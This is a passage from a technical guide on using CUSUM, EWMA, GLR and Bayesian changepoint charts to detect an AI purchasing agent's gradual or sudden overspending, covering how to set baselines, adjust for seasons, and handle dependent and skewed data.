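Butt's detector includes a CUSUM for yes/no data with a limit of 3.0. Each bad rating adds about 1.1 to the sum, so an alarm needs at least three of them. Depending on the type of attack, only 19 to 59% of attackers received enough ratings to trigger an alarm. Among those, the median number of ratings before the alarm ranged from 3 to 18. The simulated attackers followed fixed strategies from the start, so the experiment measures how well short records separate good accounts from bad ones, not how quickly a CUSUM detects a change in an honest account.

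The typical payer on x402 has nearly as little data, with at most 11 payments in nine months. With 11 purchases and a known baseline, a single fixed-sample test has 80% power only for shifts of at least 0.75 standard deviations. Under the running example's assumptions, a shift of that size puts prices about 8% above the reference or, on a chart of logarithms, makes amounts more than twice as large as before.

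## Setting the baseline and allowing for season, price and dependence

The delays in the last section apply when the owner knows the agent's normal mean and standard deviation. In practice the owner estimates both from past purchases, and a chart sensitive to small shifts is also sensitive to small errors in those estimates. Zwetsloot and Woodall point out that a CUSUM reacts to an error in the baseline mean as if it were a shift. This reaction is stronger when the chart is tuned to a smaller shift.

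### From purchase history to a working chart

The owner starts with a period of purchases judged acceptable, preferably after checking a sample of receipts for existing overspending. The owner then removes outliers that have an explanation, such as a duplicate charge or a laptop the owner asked for. Removing purchases just because they are large makes the standard deviation too small. With bell-curve data, deleting everything more than two standard deviations from the mean would make the standard deviation about 12% too low. On a chart tuned to a shift of 0.1, the mean wait for a false alarm would then drop from 10,000 transactions to about 4,800.

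The remaining purchases give the mean and standard deviation. The owner keeps both fixed and compares every later purchase with them until there is a good reason to replace them. Statisticians call this preparation Phase I and the later monitoring Phase II.

Before relying on the chart, the owner should replay it on purchases that weren't used to estimate the baseline. With the purchases unchanged, the chart should rarely signal. To simulate a lasting 5% increase, the owner then adds ln(1.05) to the log of every amount from a random starting point onward, counts the purchases until the alarm, and repeats this from many other starting points. With reference prices and one false alarm per 10,000 purchases, the count should average about 51. Other forms of overspending are worth trying too, such as a 13% premium on two purchases in five.

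A replay without alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If the chart raises no alarms over 1,200 held-out purchases, the true mean wait for a false alarm could still be as short as 400 purchases (at 95% confidence). An owner who keeps adjusting the limit until the replay looks good needs fresh purchases for the next test, because the limit is now fitted to the old ones.

### What an error in the baseline does

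For n independent transactions, the standard error of the baseline mean (its typical distance from the true mean) is 1/√n standard deviations, which is 0.1 for 100 transactions and 0.02 for 2,500. The table uses Siegmund's formula for the chart tuned to δ = 0.1, with k = 0.05 and h ≈ 38.9.

| Baseline mean (standard deviations) | Mean wait for a false alarm | Mean delay for a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
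| 0.1 too low | 600 | 245 |
| 0.02 too low | 4,300 | 470 |
| exact | 10,000 | 605 |
| 0.02 too high | 27,000 | 830 |
| 0.1 too high | 3.7 million | 10,000 |

If the baseline is 0.1 too low, normal purchases look exactly like a shift of 0.1, so false alarms come as quickly as true ones should. If it is 0.1 too high, a real shift of 0.1 only raises purchases to the supposed normal level, and the chart is useless for detecting it. About one baseline in six is too low by more than one standard error, and another one in six is too high by more than that. The illustrative agent needs 25 months to make 2,500 purchases.

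An error in the standard deviation matters less on this chart. A standard deviation estimated from 100 transactions is typically off by about 7%, and one that is 7% too low cuts the wait for a false alarm from 10,000 transactions to about 6,400. The error can matter much more on other charts. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites an example by Hawkins and Olwell in which estimating the variance put a CUSUM's false-alarm wait two orders of magnitude away from the intended one. In Zwetsloot and Woodall's simulations, the false-alarm wait of a Shewhart chart depended almost entirely on the error in the standard deviation, while errors in the mean also affected the CUSUM and EWMA.

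Using reference prices makes the problem much smaller, because the 5% overspending is then a shift of 0.49. If the baseline is estimated from 600 purchases, which the agent makes in six months, and is one standard error too low, the mean wait is still about 4,300. On the chart tuned to 0.1, it takes 2,500 purchases to get the same result.

### How much data the published advice asks for

Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, write that a CUSUM with estimated values behaves like one with a known baseline only if the baseline contains many hundreds of readings. But *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (2016) concludes that it takes "impractically large amounts" of data to make the average wait for a false alarm similar from one baseline to another. Charts that run only briefly need less data. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative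 Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 groups of measurements for a short production run. With 25 groups, its chart ran for an average of roughly 24 to 31 checks before a false alarm, against a target of 30.

*Guaranteed in-control performance of the EWMA chart for monitoring the mean* (Diko, Chakraborti and Does, 2019) compares its advice with two earlier recommendations. The table gives the number of baseline groups, each of five measurements, for a target wait of 200 plotted points.

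| What the baseline should achieve | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An acceptable average false-alarm rate (Jones and colleagues) | 400 | 200 |
| Similar waits from one baseline to another (Saleh and colleagues) | 600 | 900 |
| 90% chance of at least 80% of the target wait (Diko and colleagues) | 900 | 400 |
| 90% chance of at least 90% of the target wait (Diko and colleagues) | 4,000 | 2,000 |
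| 90% chance of the full target wait (Diko and colleagues) | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |

A chart of single purchases would need at least as many purchases as the table lists groups. No baseline, however large, can meet the last row, because about half of all estimates of the standard deviation are at least slightly too low, and any underestimate shortens the wait before a false alarm. The recommendations also differ on whether a small λ needs more data. Saleh and colleagues found that it needs less, probably because their measure gives weight to unusually long waits, which are harmless when the concern is false alarms. The criterion used by Diko and colleagues is more relevant to an owner worried about too many false alarms, and by that criterion a small λ, which gives the chart a long memory, needs a longer baseline.

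### Raising the limit instead of collecting more data

In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) tuned a CUSUM to detect a shift of 1, with an intended mean wait of 100 observations before a false alarm. They estimated the mean and standard deviation from a baseline of 50 observations. For more than a fifth of such baselines, the mean wait was under 50 observations. They therefore raise the decision limit to make up for a short baseline.

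Their remedy uses the bootstrap, which treats the baseline data as an exact description of normal behaviour and draws many new baselines of the same size from them. For each new baseline, a program calculates how far the limit based on it falls short of the limit the chart would need. The owner then raises the limit by enough to cover the shortfall for 90% of the new baselines. Correcting the average wait for a false alarm instead does not help, because a few very long waits raise that average. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) likewise warns that early false alarms can become more likely even when the average wait gets longer.

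Gandy and Kvaløy found that their adjustment delayed detection only slightly, but they tested it on a shift of 1. The added delay is much longer for small shifts. With 50 baseline groups and λ = 0.1, Diko and colleagues had to widen the EWMA's limits from L = 2.454 to 3.16. This raised the median delay from 11 plotted points to 15 for a shift of 1, and from 66 to 198 for a shift of 0.25.

Guarding against errors in the baseline lengthens the detection delay, and we can calculate by how much for the CUSUM tuned to 0.1, allowing only for errors in the mean. With 2,500 baseline purchases, we must raise h from 38.9 to about 55 to have a 90% chance of a false-alarm wait of at least 10,000 purchases. If the baseline happens to be exact, this raises the detection delay from 605 purchases to about 930. With 100 baseline purchases, the delay would exceed 15,000 purchases, making the chart useless.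 With reference prices, 100 baseline purchases are enough for a usable chart, because the same guarantee lengthens the delay only from 51 purchases to about 90.

### Self-starting charts for short histories

A self-starting CUSUM, which Hawkins proposed in 1987, needs no separate baseline period. It compares each purchase with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier ones, then updates both. Because early estimates are unreliable, it also shrinks large early deviations.

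Suppose the first ten purchases average 1% above their reference prices, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the eleventh costs 25% more than its reference. That price is about 2.1 estimated standard deviations above the mean. The method multiplies this by √(10/11) and looks up the result in Student's t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a bell curve to allow for the small sample. The probability of a value at least this high is about 3.6%. The value with the same probability on a bell curve is 1.8, which the chart adds to its sum before subtracting the allowance.

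If the data follow a bell curve, these converted values behave exactly like values standardised with a known baseline, so the usual decision limits apply. The calculation can start after three purchases. Ross (2013), in *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters*, starts a related method only after the twentieth observation, arguing that changes are increasingly hard to detect with fewer. *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (2017) extends the self-starting idea to data that don't follow a bell curve by updating estimates of the quantiles instead.

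Statisticians disagree about how much this solves. Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer objected in 2015 that users with different early readings would still have different waits before a false alarm. Lombard and Hawkins reply that this is true only of users who return to the same early readings after every alarm, and that the method requires fresh ones each time. Their reply seems right for an owner who follows that rule, because the risk of a false alarm, assessed before the readings come in, is then correct. It doesn't cover an owner who reuses one baseline after each alarm or shares it among several agents. Gandy and Kvaløy argue that the wait that matters in those cases is the one for that particular baseline.

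A self-starting chart with the correct false-alarm rate can still miss a shift, because purchases made after the agent starts overspending raise the running mean. If a shift of size δ begins after m normal purchases, the gap between new purchases and the running mean halves after another m. The gap then equals the allowance, and the sum stops rising on average, after the shift has added only about 0.19 × δ × m. For the shift alone to push the sum to a limit set for one false alarm per 10,000 purchases, the chart needs about 2,000 normal purchases before a shift of 0.1, or about 140 before a 5% overspend measured against reference prices. A self-starting chart therefore suits a new agent with good reference prices much better than one with only a list of amounts.

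### Removing seasons and general price rises

Spending can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. If purchases are 20% larger in December, the log of each amount rises by 0.18. The chart tuned to a shift of 0.1 subtracts an allowance of 0.05 from each purchase, so it gains about 13 over the month's 100 purchases, a third of the way to an alarm.

The usual solution is to predict each amount from the calendar and chart the residual, the part that the prediction doesn't explain:

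residual = ln(amount) − (baseline mean + weekday effect + month-end effect + seasonal effect + rise in ln(price index))

A regression on the baseline purchases estimates all the calendar effects at once. The owner then divides each residual by the residuals' standard deviation and runs the chart as before.

The price index has to come from outside the agent's own purchases, or it will rise with the overspending and hide it. Current reference prices from other sellers already include general price rises, but a list fixed on the first day does not. With prices rising 3% a year and a standard deviation of 0.10, normal purchases would drift up by 0.3 standard deviations a year against a fixed list. After about ten months, this drift would exceed the 0.24 allowance of the chart tuned to 5% overspending, and its sum would start rising towards an alarm. An index for the goods the agent buys is better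 than a general one, since paper can become more expensive while monitors become cheaper.

For the same reason, the model should include only variables the agent can't influence. It can include the date but not the seller or the product tier, because if the model predicted higher prices for premium sellers, a drift towards them would not show up as a deviation from the baseline.

Every estimated effect adds error to the predicted normal amount. In a regression with p coefficients and n baseline purchases, the typical error in that prediction is about √(p/n) standard deviations. A model with a mean, six weekday effects, a month-end effect and eleven monthly effects has 19 coefficients. With a year of data containing 1,200 purchases, its typical error is 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for a plain mean. The errors partly cancel over a full year, but the error in the November estimate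 recurs every November. Replacing the eleven monthly effects with a smooth yearly curve that has two coefficients would reduce the typical error to 0.09.

With only one year of purchases, you can't tell a December habit from something that happened once in December, so estimating seasonal effects takes at least two years of purchases or outside data. Gandy and Kvaløy's bootstrap can allow for errors in a fitted regression by redrawing whole purchases, each with its date, and refitting the model every time. In their simulation with three explanatory variables, the adjusted limits worked about as well as they did without a regression.

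### When one purchase resembles the next

The formulas also assume that purchases are independent. In practice a large project can produce a week of large orders, and a supplier's sale can make several purchases in a row cheap. In a first-order autoregressive pattern, the simplest model of such dependence, each deviation from the mean equals a fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh random variation. The correlation between neighbours is φ, and the variance of a long sum grows by this factor:

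(1 + φ) / (1 − φ) = 1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 1.86 for φ = 0.3

Because a CUSUM is a sum, dependence also makes its random swings larger. On the chart tuned to 0.1, the wait for a false alarm falls from 10,000 transactions to roughly 2,000. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce it to about 5,400, and an owner with 100 baseline purchases could easily overlook a correlation that small, because the estimate's standard error would also be about 0.1. Dependence makes the baseline less reliable as well. With φ = 0.3, 2,500 purchases estimate the mean only as accurately as about 1,350 independent ones.

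One remedy is to subtract φ times the previous deviation from each deviation and chart what remains. Ross notes that a statistical model can usually remove dependence this way, leaving independent residuals. The standard formulas then apply, but this does not restore the sensitivity lost to dependence. A lasting shift of 0.1 shrinks to 0.07 in the residuals, whose standard deviation is 0.95, so the effective δ is about 0.073. With one false alarm per 10,000 transactions, the mean delay is about 920 transactions instead of 605. Raising the limit on the original chart to about 63 has much the same effect.

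When the dependence is more complicated, setting the limit by simulation is easier. Even for the simple autoregressive pattern, *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) finds no analytic solution to the equations for the false-alarm wait and the delay, and estimates both by random sampling. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) sets a CUSUM limit with a block bootstrap, which joins randomly chosen blocks of consecutive observations to keep neighbouring observations together. The method runs the chart on many such sequences and adjusts the limit until the average false-alarm wait matches the target.

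An owner can do the same with normal purchases, and can build test histories far longer than the held-out record. The blocks have to be longer than the dependence lasts. With φ = 0.3, the correlation is below 0.03 after three purchases, so blocks of 50 purchases are more than long enough, but projects that last a month need blocks of several months. The method can't reproduce events missing from the record, such as a first Christmas.

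### Why a rolling baseline hides drift

The owner could avoid this maintenance by updating the baseline automatically, for example by comparing each purchase with the mean of the previous 200. That baseline would adjust to seasons and inflation, but it would also adjust to slow overspending, which could then go undetected.

Suppose the average rises by 0.0005 standard deviations per transaction. The mean of the previous 200 transactions lags about 100 transactions behind, so the gap on the chart is always about:

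0.0005 × 100 = 0.05

This gap equals the allowance of the chart tuned to 0.1, so the sum does not tend to rise. After 5,000 transactions the true change is 2.5 standard deviations, or 28% more paid when reference prices are used, yet the gap is still 0.05. The chart may signal by chance, but the alarm would not show how far prices have moved. With a frozen baseline, the gap grows with every transaction, and the sum passes its limit after roughly 500, when the change is only 0.25 standard deviations. The charts for gradual growth in the next section also depend on a frozen baseline.

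A rolling baseline, like Stotsky's adaptive limit for card payments, also absorbs sudden shifts. After a jump of 0.1, the gap between the new level and the baseline shrinks to the allowance within 100 transactions. By then the jump has added only about 2.5 to the sum, which must reach 38.9 to raise an alarm.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes monitoring that compares a recent window of data with a reference period. Using a recent window is harmless in this design as long as the reference period doesn't move forward with it.

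### When to reset the baseline

A frozen baseline eventually goes out of date, and the owner has to decide which changes to accept as normal. The safest rule is to reset the baseline only for a documented cause, never just because the chart keeps signalling.

| What has happened | What to do with the baseline |
|---|---|
| An alarm with no explanation yet | Keep it and investigate |
| An alarm traced to a harmless one-off order | Keep it and restart the sum at zero |
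| A general rise in market prices | Keep it and update the price index |
| The owner assigns a new kind of errand | Start a separate baseline for those purchases |
| A new model or new instructions | Keep the old baseline until a review accepts the new spending level |
| The owner has corrected some overspending | Return to the old baseline, with a head start |
| More audited, normal purchases have accumulated | Re-estimate from the combined record |

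The row on new models matters most for an AI agent. If an owner resets the baseline on the day of an update, any overspending by the new model counts as normal from the start. A model may also change without notice. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time, though some of those differences may be ordinary randomness between runs.

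Each reset also shortens the baseline, so the owner needs a higher limit or a self-starting chart until enough new purchases accumulate.

Five resets that each accept a 2% rise let spending grow by 10.4%, though each one looks reasonable on its own. The owner should therefore keep the original baseline and compare current spending with it at every reset. With reference prices, the difference between an original baseline of 600 purchases and the latest 100 has a standard error of about 1%, so a 10% rise would be unmistakable. With logarithms alone, the standard error is about 11%, and the same rise could easily be chance.

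## When the shift is of unknown size or grows gradually

To tune a CUSUM, the owner has to guess how far spending will move. The 5% overspending gives a δ of about 0.5 with reference prices, but another fault might give 0.1 or 1. The table shows the effect of a wrong guess, calculated with Siegmund's formula at a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 transactions.

| Actual shift (standard deviations) | CUSUM tuned to that shift | CUSUM tuned to 0.1 | CUSUM tuned to 0.5 | Four CUSUMs together |
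|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 605 | 605 | 1,490 | 870 |
| 0.25 | 153 | 188 | 204 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 87 | 49 | 60 |
| 1 | 15 | 42 | 18 | 18 |

Like the textbook setting, the chart tuned to 0.5 detects a shift of 0.1 only if a run of high values occurs by chance. Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, warn that a CUSUM can have almost no power against changes less than half the size it is tuned for. Guessing too low delays detection less than guessing too high. The chart tuned to 0.1 takes 87 transactions to detect a shift of 0.5, compared with 49 for the chart tuned to 0.5, because its decision limit is about three times as high.

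### Several CUSUMs side by side

The simplest remedy is to run several CUSUMs with different allowances and investigate when any of them signals. Each chart adds false alarms, so each needs a higher limit. The last column of the table gives the delay of the best-suited chart among four tuned to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, each set to one false alarm per 40,000 transactions. Together the four give at most about one false alarm per 10,000 transactions, and probably fewer, because the same run of high prices tends to set off several charts at once. The true delays are slightly shorter than those in the table, since another chart sometimes signals first.

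Making each chart's false alarms four times rarer adds about ln(4)/I transactions to the delay, which is 11 transactions for a shift of 0.5 and nearly 280 for a shift of 0.1. The added computation is negligible, at four additions per transaction.

To test how many sizes are enough, Romano and colleagues compared grids of 10 and 20 CUSUMs with a search over every size, allowing one false alarm per million observations. The grid of 10 was slightly faster than the full search when the true shift matched one of its sizes, but could be much slower for shifts between or outside them. With the grid of 20, the differences were small except at the ends of the range. Charts that add up only a fixed number of recent values did worst. In one example, a chart of the last 50 values quickly caught a shift of 1 but missed a shift of 0.2.

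### Searching every starting point and size

The generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR, removes the need for a grid. For a shift of size μ that began w transactions ago, the log likelihood ratio is μS − wμ²/2, where S is the sum of the last w standardised values. It is largest when μ equals S/w, the average since the supposed start:

best log likelihood ratio = S² / (2w)

The chart calculates this for every w and signals when the largest value passes a limit. An owner interested only in overspending ignores starting points with a negative S.

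In the 11 purchases from the CUSUM example, the last seven values add up to 9.3, which gives a score of 9.3²/14 ≈ 6.2, higher than for any other starting point. The best explanation is therefore a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations beginning with the fifth purchase. The CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1 gave those seven purchases a score of 5.8.

A GLR chart needs a higher limit than a tuned CUSUM, because searching over shift sizes also finds better fits to random variation. The extra delay seems modest. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (2025) includes a GLR chart for changes in both the mean and the standard deviation, with a false alarm about every 490 observations. When the mean rose by 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and the standard deviation fell to 0.9, it signalled after 91, 34 and 11 observations. The best EWMA settings in Lucas and Saccucci's table took 77,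 29 and 10, but choosing them requires knowing the shift in advance. The comparison is rough because the standard deviation changed only in the GLR experiment.

The search also takes more computing as the record grows, since after n purchases there are n possible starting points. The added computing is negligible for an agent making 1,200 purchases a year, but the x402 wallet with 13.2 million payments would need about 87 trillion calculations in total. Lorden's 1971 paper offered a partial solution for owners willing to name the smallest shift worth detecting. The program runs a CUSUM tuned to that shift and searches only the starting points since the CUSUM last reset.

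### Averaging over sizes instead of choosing the best

A mixture chart averages the likelihood ratio over many shift sizes, using weights fixed in advance. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, compare this to a gambler who splits a stake over several bets. The weights need not reflect beliefs about which size is likely. If the true size has a quarter of the weight, the average is at least a quarter of the likelihood ratio for that size. The chart therefore loses at most ln(4) units of evidence, the same loss as from running four CUSUMs.

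If the weights follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the average has a simple formula:

average likelihood ratio = exp[S²τ² / (2(1 + wτ²))] / √(1 + wτ²)

For the seven high purchases and τ = 1, this average is about 79, compared with about 480 for the best-fitting size alone. It is lower because much of the weight falls on sizes that fit those purchases badly. A small τ suits an owner looking for small shifts, because it puts less weight on sizes far larger than any expected shift.

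Mixtures also make false alarms easy to limit. As in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, the program can add up the average ratios for all starting points. If it signals when this total reaches 10,000, the mean wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 transactions. The program needs only one running total per size if the mixture uses a few fixed sizes, but with bell-curve weights it has to keep every starting point, as the GLR does.

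### How FOCuS makes the full search cheap

Romano and colleagues' FOCuS algorithm gives exactly the same result as the GLR search while keeping very few starting points. For any given shift size, a new purchase adds the same amount to the score of every earlier starting point. A starting point that scores below the others at every size can therefore never catch up, so the program can delete it.

After the 11 purchases in the example, only three starting points remain. The third purchase is the best start for shifts smaller than 0.7 standard deviations, the fifth for shifts between 0.7 and 2.35, and the ninth for shifts between 2.35 and about 3.1. For larger shifts, "no shift" fits the data better. The program stores each remaining starting point's position and the running total there. When a purchase arrives, the program adds one starting point, deletes those that can no longer be the best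 for any shift size, and calculates S²/(2w) for the rest.

When nothing has changed, the average number of candidates after n observations is at most ln(n) + 1 in each direction. This limit is below 15 for a million observations and about 17 for the busy x402 wallet. Romano and colleagues' program processed a million observations in under a second on an ordinary computer.

*focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes free software for R and Python. The software can be set to look only for rises, and it handles counts, yes/no data and values that depend on the previous one. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) gives a faster way to check the remaining candidates for such data. An owner with one agent and 100 purchases a month doesn't need the speed, but can still benefit from a chart that requires no guess about the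 shift.

### When the normal level is unknown too

A GLR chart can also estimate the normal level from the stream itself, by comparing the average before each possible starting point with the average after it. Ross tested a version that looks for changes in both the mean and the standard deviation, without knowing either value before or after the change. The table gives his mean delays with one false alarm per 500 observations. The last column repeats the best EWMA delays from Lucas and Saccucci, who assume a known baseline and the same false-alarm rate.

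| Shift (standard deviations) | Unknown baseline, shift after 25 observations | Unknown baseline, shift after 100 observations | Known baseline, best EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 436 | 342 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 335 | 107 | 29 |
| 1 | 64 | 17.5 | 10.3 |

If the 5% overspending began after 25 normal purchases, Ross's chart would take about 335 more purchases to signal, even with reference prices, and a false alarm would be likely within that time anyway.

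As with a self-starting chart, a short history limits the evidence however long the overspending lasts. If m normal purchases come before the shift and w after it, the shift contributes about this much to the log likelihood ratio:

[m × w / (m + w)] × δ²/2

This can never exceed m × δ²/2. This maximum is 3.1 for both a shift of 0.5 after 25 purchases and a shift of 0.25 after 100, which explains why the delays are so similar. Ross's limit is about 8 on this scale, so an alarm depends heavily on chance.

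Ross's chart improves on a 2005 design by Hawkins and Zamba, which took 388 observations in the first of these cases, compared with 335 for Ross's. The older design needed a higher limit because it gave inflated scores to splits that left only a few observations on one side. A fixed baseline is still better at finding small shifts if the owner has a long audited history. Romano and colleagues found that FOCuS detected very small changes sooner with a fixed baseline, provided the baseline sample was about as large as the record before the change. When the baseline sample was small, estimating the level from the stream worked better.

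### The probability of a recent change

The charts so far compare a score with a limit. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead calculate the probability of each possible time since the latest change. They call this time the run length, which is different from a chart's average run length.

The owner first chooses H, the assumed chance of a change at each transaction, and a prior, which states how plausible each spending level is before any data arrive. For each possible run length, the program then works out how well the new purchase fits the earlier purchases in that run. It multiplies the result by the run length's current probability and by 1 − H to get the unscaled probability that the run continues. Multiplying by H instead and adding over all run lengths gives the unscaled probability that a new run begins. Finally, the program rescales the probabilities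 so that they add up to 1.

The computation per purchase grows with the length of the record, as in the GLR search. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely run lengths once their combined probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average computation per purchase then depends on the typical time between changes, not on the record's length.

The probability that a shift has begun depends strongly on the assumed rate of changes. Suppose the only possible change is a single rise of one standard deviation. With one change expected per 2,400 purchases, the 11 purchases in the example give a probability of 31%. The probability is 81% with one change per 250, the average gap that Adams and MacKay assumed for daily stock returns, and 10% with one per 10,000. The CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 signals on these purchases regardless of how common shifts are.

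If the assumptions are right, 90% of the alarms raised at a 90% probability of a shift are genuine. A false-alarm rate doesn't measure the share of alarms that are genuine, because it covers only periods when nothing has changed. With one false alarm per 10,000 purchases, about four alarms in five would be genuine if there were one real shift per 2,400 purchases, but only one in five if there were one per 40,000. The Bayesian probability accounts for how often shifts occur, but it is only as reliable as the assumed rate of shifts. The owner can find a Bayesian alarm's false-alarm rate by running it on simulated normal purchases.

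The prior for spending levels matters just as much. Ross compared his likelihood-ratio method with a similar Bayesian one on simulated waiting times, where the average rate of events doubled from 5 to 10 after the 50th observation. The likelihood-ratio method signalled at about the 76th observation on average, and gave a false alarm before the change in 14% of runs. With a prior centred between the two true rates, the Bayesian method signalled at about the 68th, with only 2% false alarms. With a prior concentrated on much lower rates, it signalled at about the 133rd, with 4% false alarms. In a related experiment, the Bayesian method detected no changes at all with an extremely flat prior, because the prior spread its weight over so many implausible values that "no change" was always favoured. An owner looking for a 5% overspend therefore needs a prior that favours changes of a few per cent.

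### Overspending that grows a little at a time

Prices may also creep up instead of jumping. In a linear drift, the mean rises by b standard deviations with each transaction, so the i-th transaction after the start lies b × i above the baseline on average. Its information is (b × i)²/2. Since 1² + 2² + … + n² is about n³/3, the total after n transactions is:

total information ≈ b²n³ / 6

To a first approximation, detection comes when this total reaches ln γ, where γ is the average run length without a change. Solving for n gives:

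delay ≈ (6 ln γ / b²)^(1/3)

For b = 0.001 and γ = 10,000, the delay is about 380 transactions, by which time the shift has grown to 0.38 standard deviations.

With reference prices, this drift is a price rise of about 1% a month. The alarm would come after nearly four months, with prices 4% too high and about $290 overspent. On a chart of logarithms, the same price rise gives a b of only 0.0001. The formula then gives a delay of about 1,770 purchases, or 18 months, by which time prices would be 19% too high and the agent would have overspent by about $6,600. The delay is only 4.6 times as long for a drift one-tenth the size, because a drift that continues eventually becomes a large shift. These figures assume a fixed baseline, since a rolling one absorbs the drift.

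The formula is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove a general version for changes that develop over time. In the limit of rare false alarms, no method has a shorter worst-case delay than the time the total information takes to reach ln γ. In the same limit, a CUSUM that searches a limited window of starting points achieves this delay if the pattern of growth is known.

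At ordinary false-alarm rates, the formula usually overstates the delay. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* reproduces published delays from several studies. The table compares the formula with the delays for Gan's (1991) two-sided EWMA (λ = 0.047) and for the one-sided EWMA (λ = 0.035) in Zou, Liu and Wang's *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes subject to drifts* (2009).

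| Drift per transaction (b) | Formula, γ = 500 | Gan's EWMA, γ = 500 | Formula, γ = 1,730 | Zou and colleagues' EWMA, γ = 1,730 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 334 | 185 | 355 | 215 |
| 0.01 | 72 | 53 | 76 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 16.5 | 15.5 |

The formula works well for fast drifts but gives delays 65 to 80% too long at b = 0.001. As with sudden small shifts, the cause is that ln γ is much more evidence than an alarm needs. The formula also overestimates the delay in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991), where an EWMA with λ = 0.133 took 54 transactions at b = 0.01 and the formula gives 72. If the error at γ = 10,000 were as large as in Zou and colleagues' case, the true delay at b = 0.001 would be about 230 transactions instead of the 380 given by the formula. A badly tuned chart can still be slower than the formula predicts. Gan's EWMA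 with a short memory (λ = 0.676) took 82 transactions at b = 0.01.

The formula fails for very slow drifts. At b = 0.0001 and γ = 500, it gives a delay of about 1,550 transactions, roughly three times the average wait for a false alarm. Gan's chart signalled after 424 transactions on average, not much sooner than the 500 it would take with no drift.

A GLR search for sudden shifts handles drift almost as well as a chart designed for it, which would give later purchases more weight because the shift is larger by then. When the mean has been rising steadily for n transactions, the best-fitting sudden shift covers the last two-thirds of them and captures 8/9 of the available information. By the first-order formula, losing the other 1/9 lengthens the delay by only about 4%. An owner can therefore use FOCuS for drifts too, although it will tend to place the start of the overspending too late.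 Free tools can calculate the delay for a specific chart, such as a one-sided CUSUM (R Documentation, *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*).

Overspending may follow no simple pattern. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) studies changes that vary over time in unknown ways, and looks for methods that minimize the worst-case delay. The owner can tune a CUSUM chart to the smallest excess worth catching. If every purchase after the change is at least that far above normal on average, with the same random variation, the mean delay can't be longer than for a constant shift of that size.

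Overspending that fades is harder to detect. Liang and colleagues show that detection becomes extremely poor when the information per transaction falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of transactions since the start. The excess would then be half its initial size by the fourth purchase and a tenth by the hundredth. The total information grows only with the logarithm of n, so more purchases add very little evidence.

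## When amounts are skewed, heavy-tailed or full of outliers

The false-alarm rates and delays so far assume that measurements follow a bell curve, but purchase amounts rarely do. For the illustrative agent's dollar amounts, the upper limit of a Shewhart chart is $40 + 3 × $52.43 ≈ $197. About 1.8% of the agent's ordinary purchases cost more than that, so the chart gives a false alarm about every 55 purchases instead of every 370.

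Logarithms remove the skew if the amounts are lognormal, but they don't remove mistakes in the record. Suppose a program compares the price of a case of ten with the reference price of a single unit. The score is ln(10) ≈ 2.3, or 23 standard deviations. The CUSUM tuned to 5% overspending has a decision limit of about 13.4, so this one mistake triggers an alarm.

Outliers also slow detection because they inflate the estimated spread. If 1% of the baseline purchases contained this mistake, the standard deviation of the scores would be 0.25 instead of 0.10. The 5% overspending would then have a δ of about 0.2 instead of 0.49, and detecting it would take about 225 purchases instead of 51. The owner can correct mistakes found in the baseline, but new ones will keep arriving while the chart runs.

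### Why a long memory helps

An average of many purchases follows a bell curve more closely than single purchases do. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is 0 for a bell curve, 2 for an exponential distribution and about 6.2 for the agent's dollar amounts. An EWMA has 44% of the skewness of the raw data at λ = 0.2, and 21% at λ = 0.05.

Borror, Montgomery and Runger (1999), in *Robustness of the EWMA Control Chart to Non-Normality*, set several charts to give a false alarm every 370 observations on average with normally distributed data, then calculated the average for other distributions. With exponential data, which are skewed, false alarms came every 55 observations on a Shewhart chart, every 163 on an EWMA with λ = 0.2, and every 369 on an EWMA with λ = 0.05. With symmetric, heavy-tailed data (Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom), they came every 76 observations on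 the Shewhart chart and every 343 on the EWMA with λ = 0.05.

A CUSUM tuned to small shifts is robust for the same reason. With exponential data, the textbook chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 averages 186 transactions between false alarms, compared with 940 for bell-curve data. The chart tuned to a shift of 0.1 standard deviations averages about 8,300, compared with 10,000. A single purchase 10 standard deviations above the mean pushes the first chart over its limit, but moves the second only a quarter of the way to its limit.

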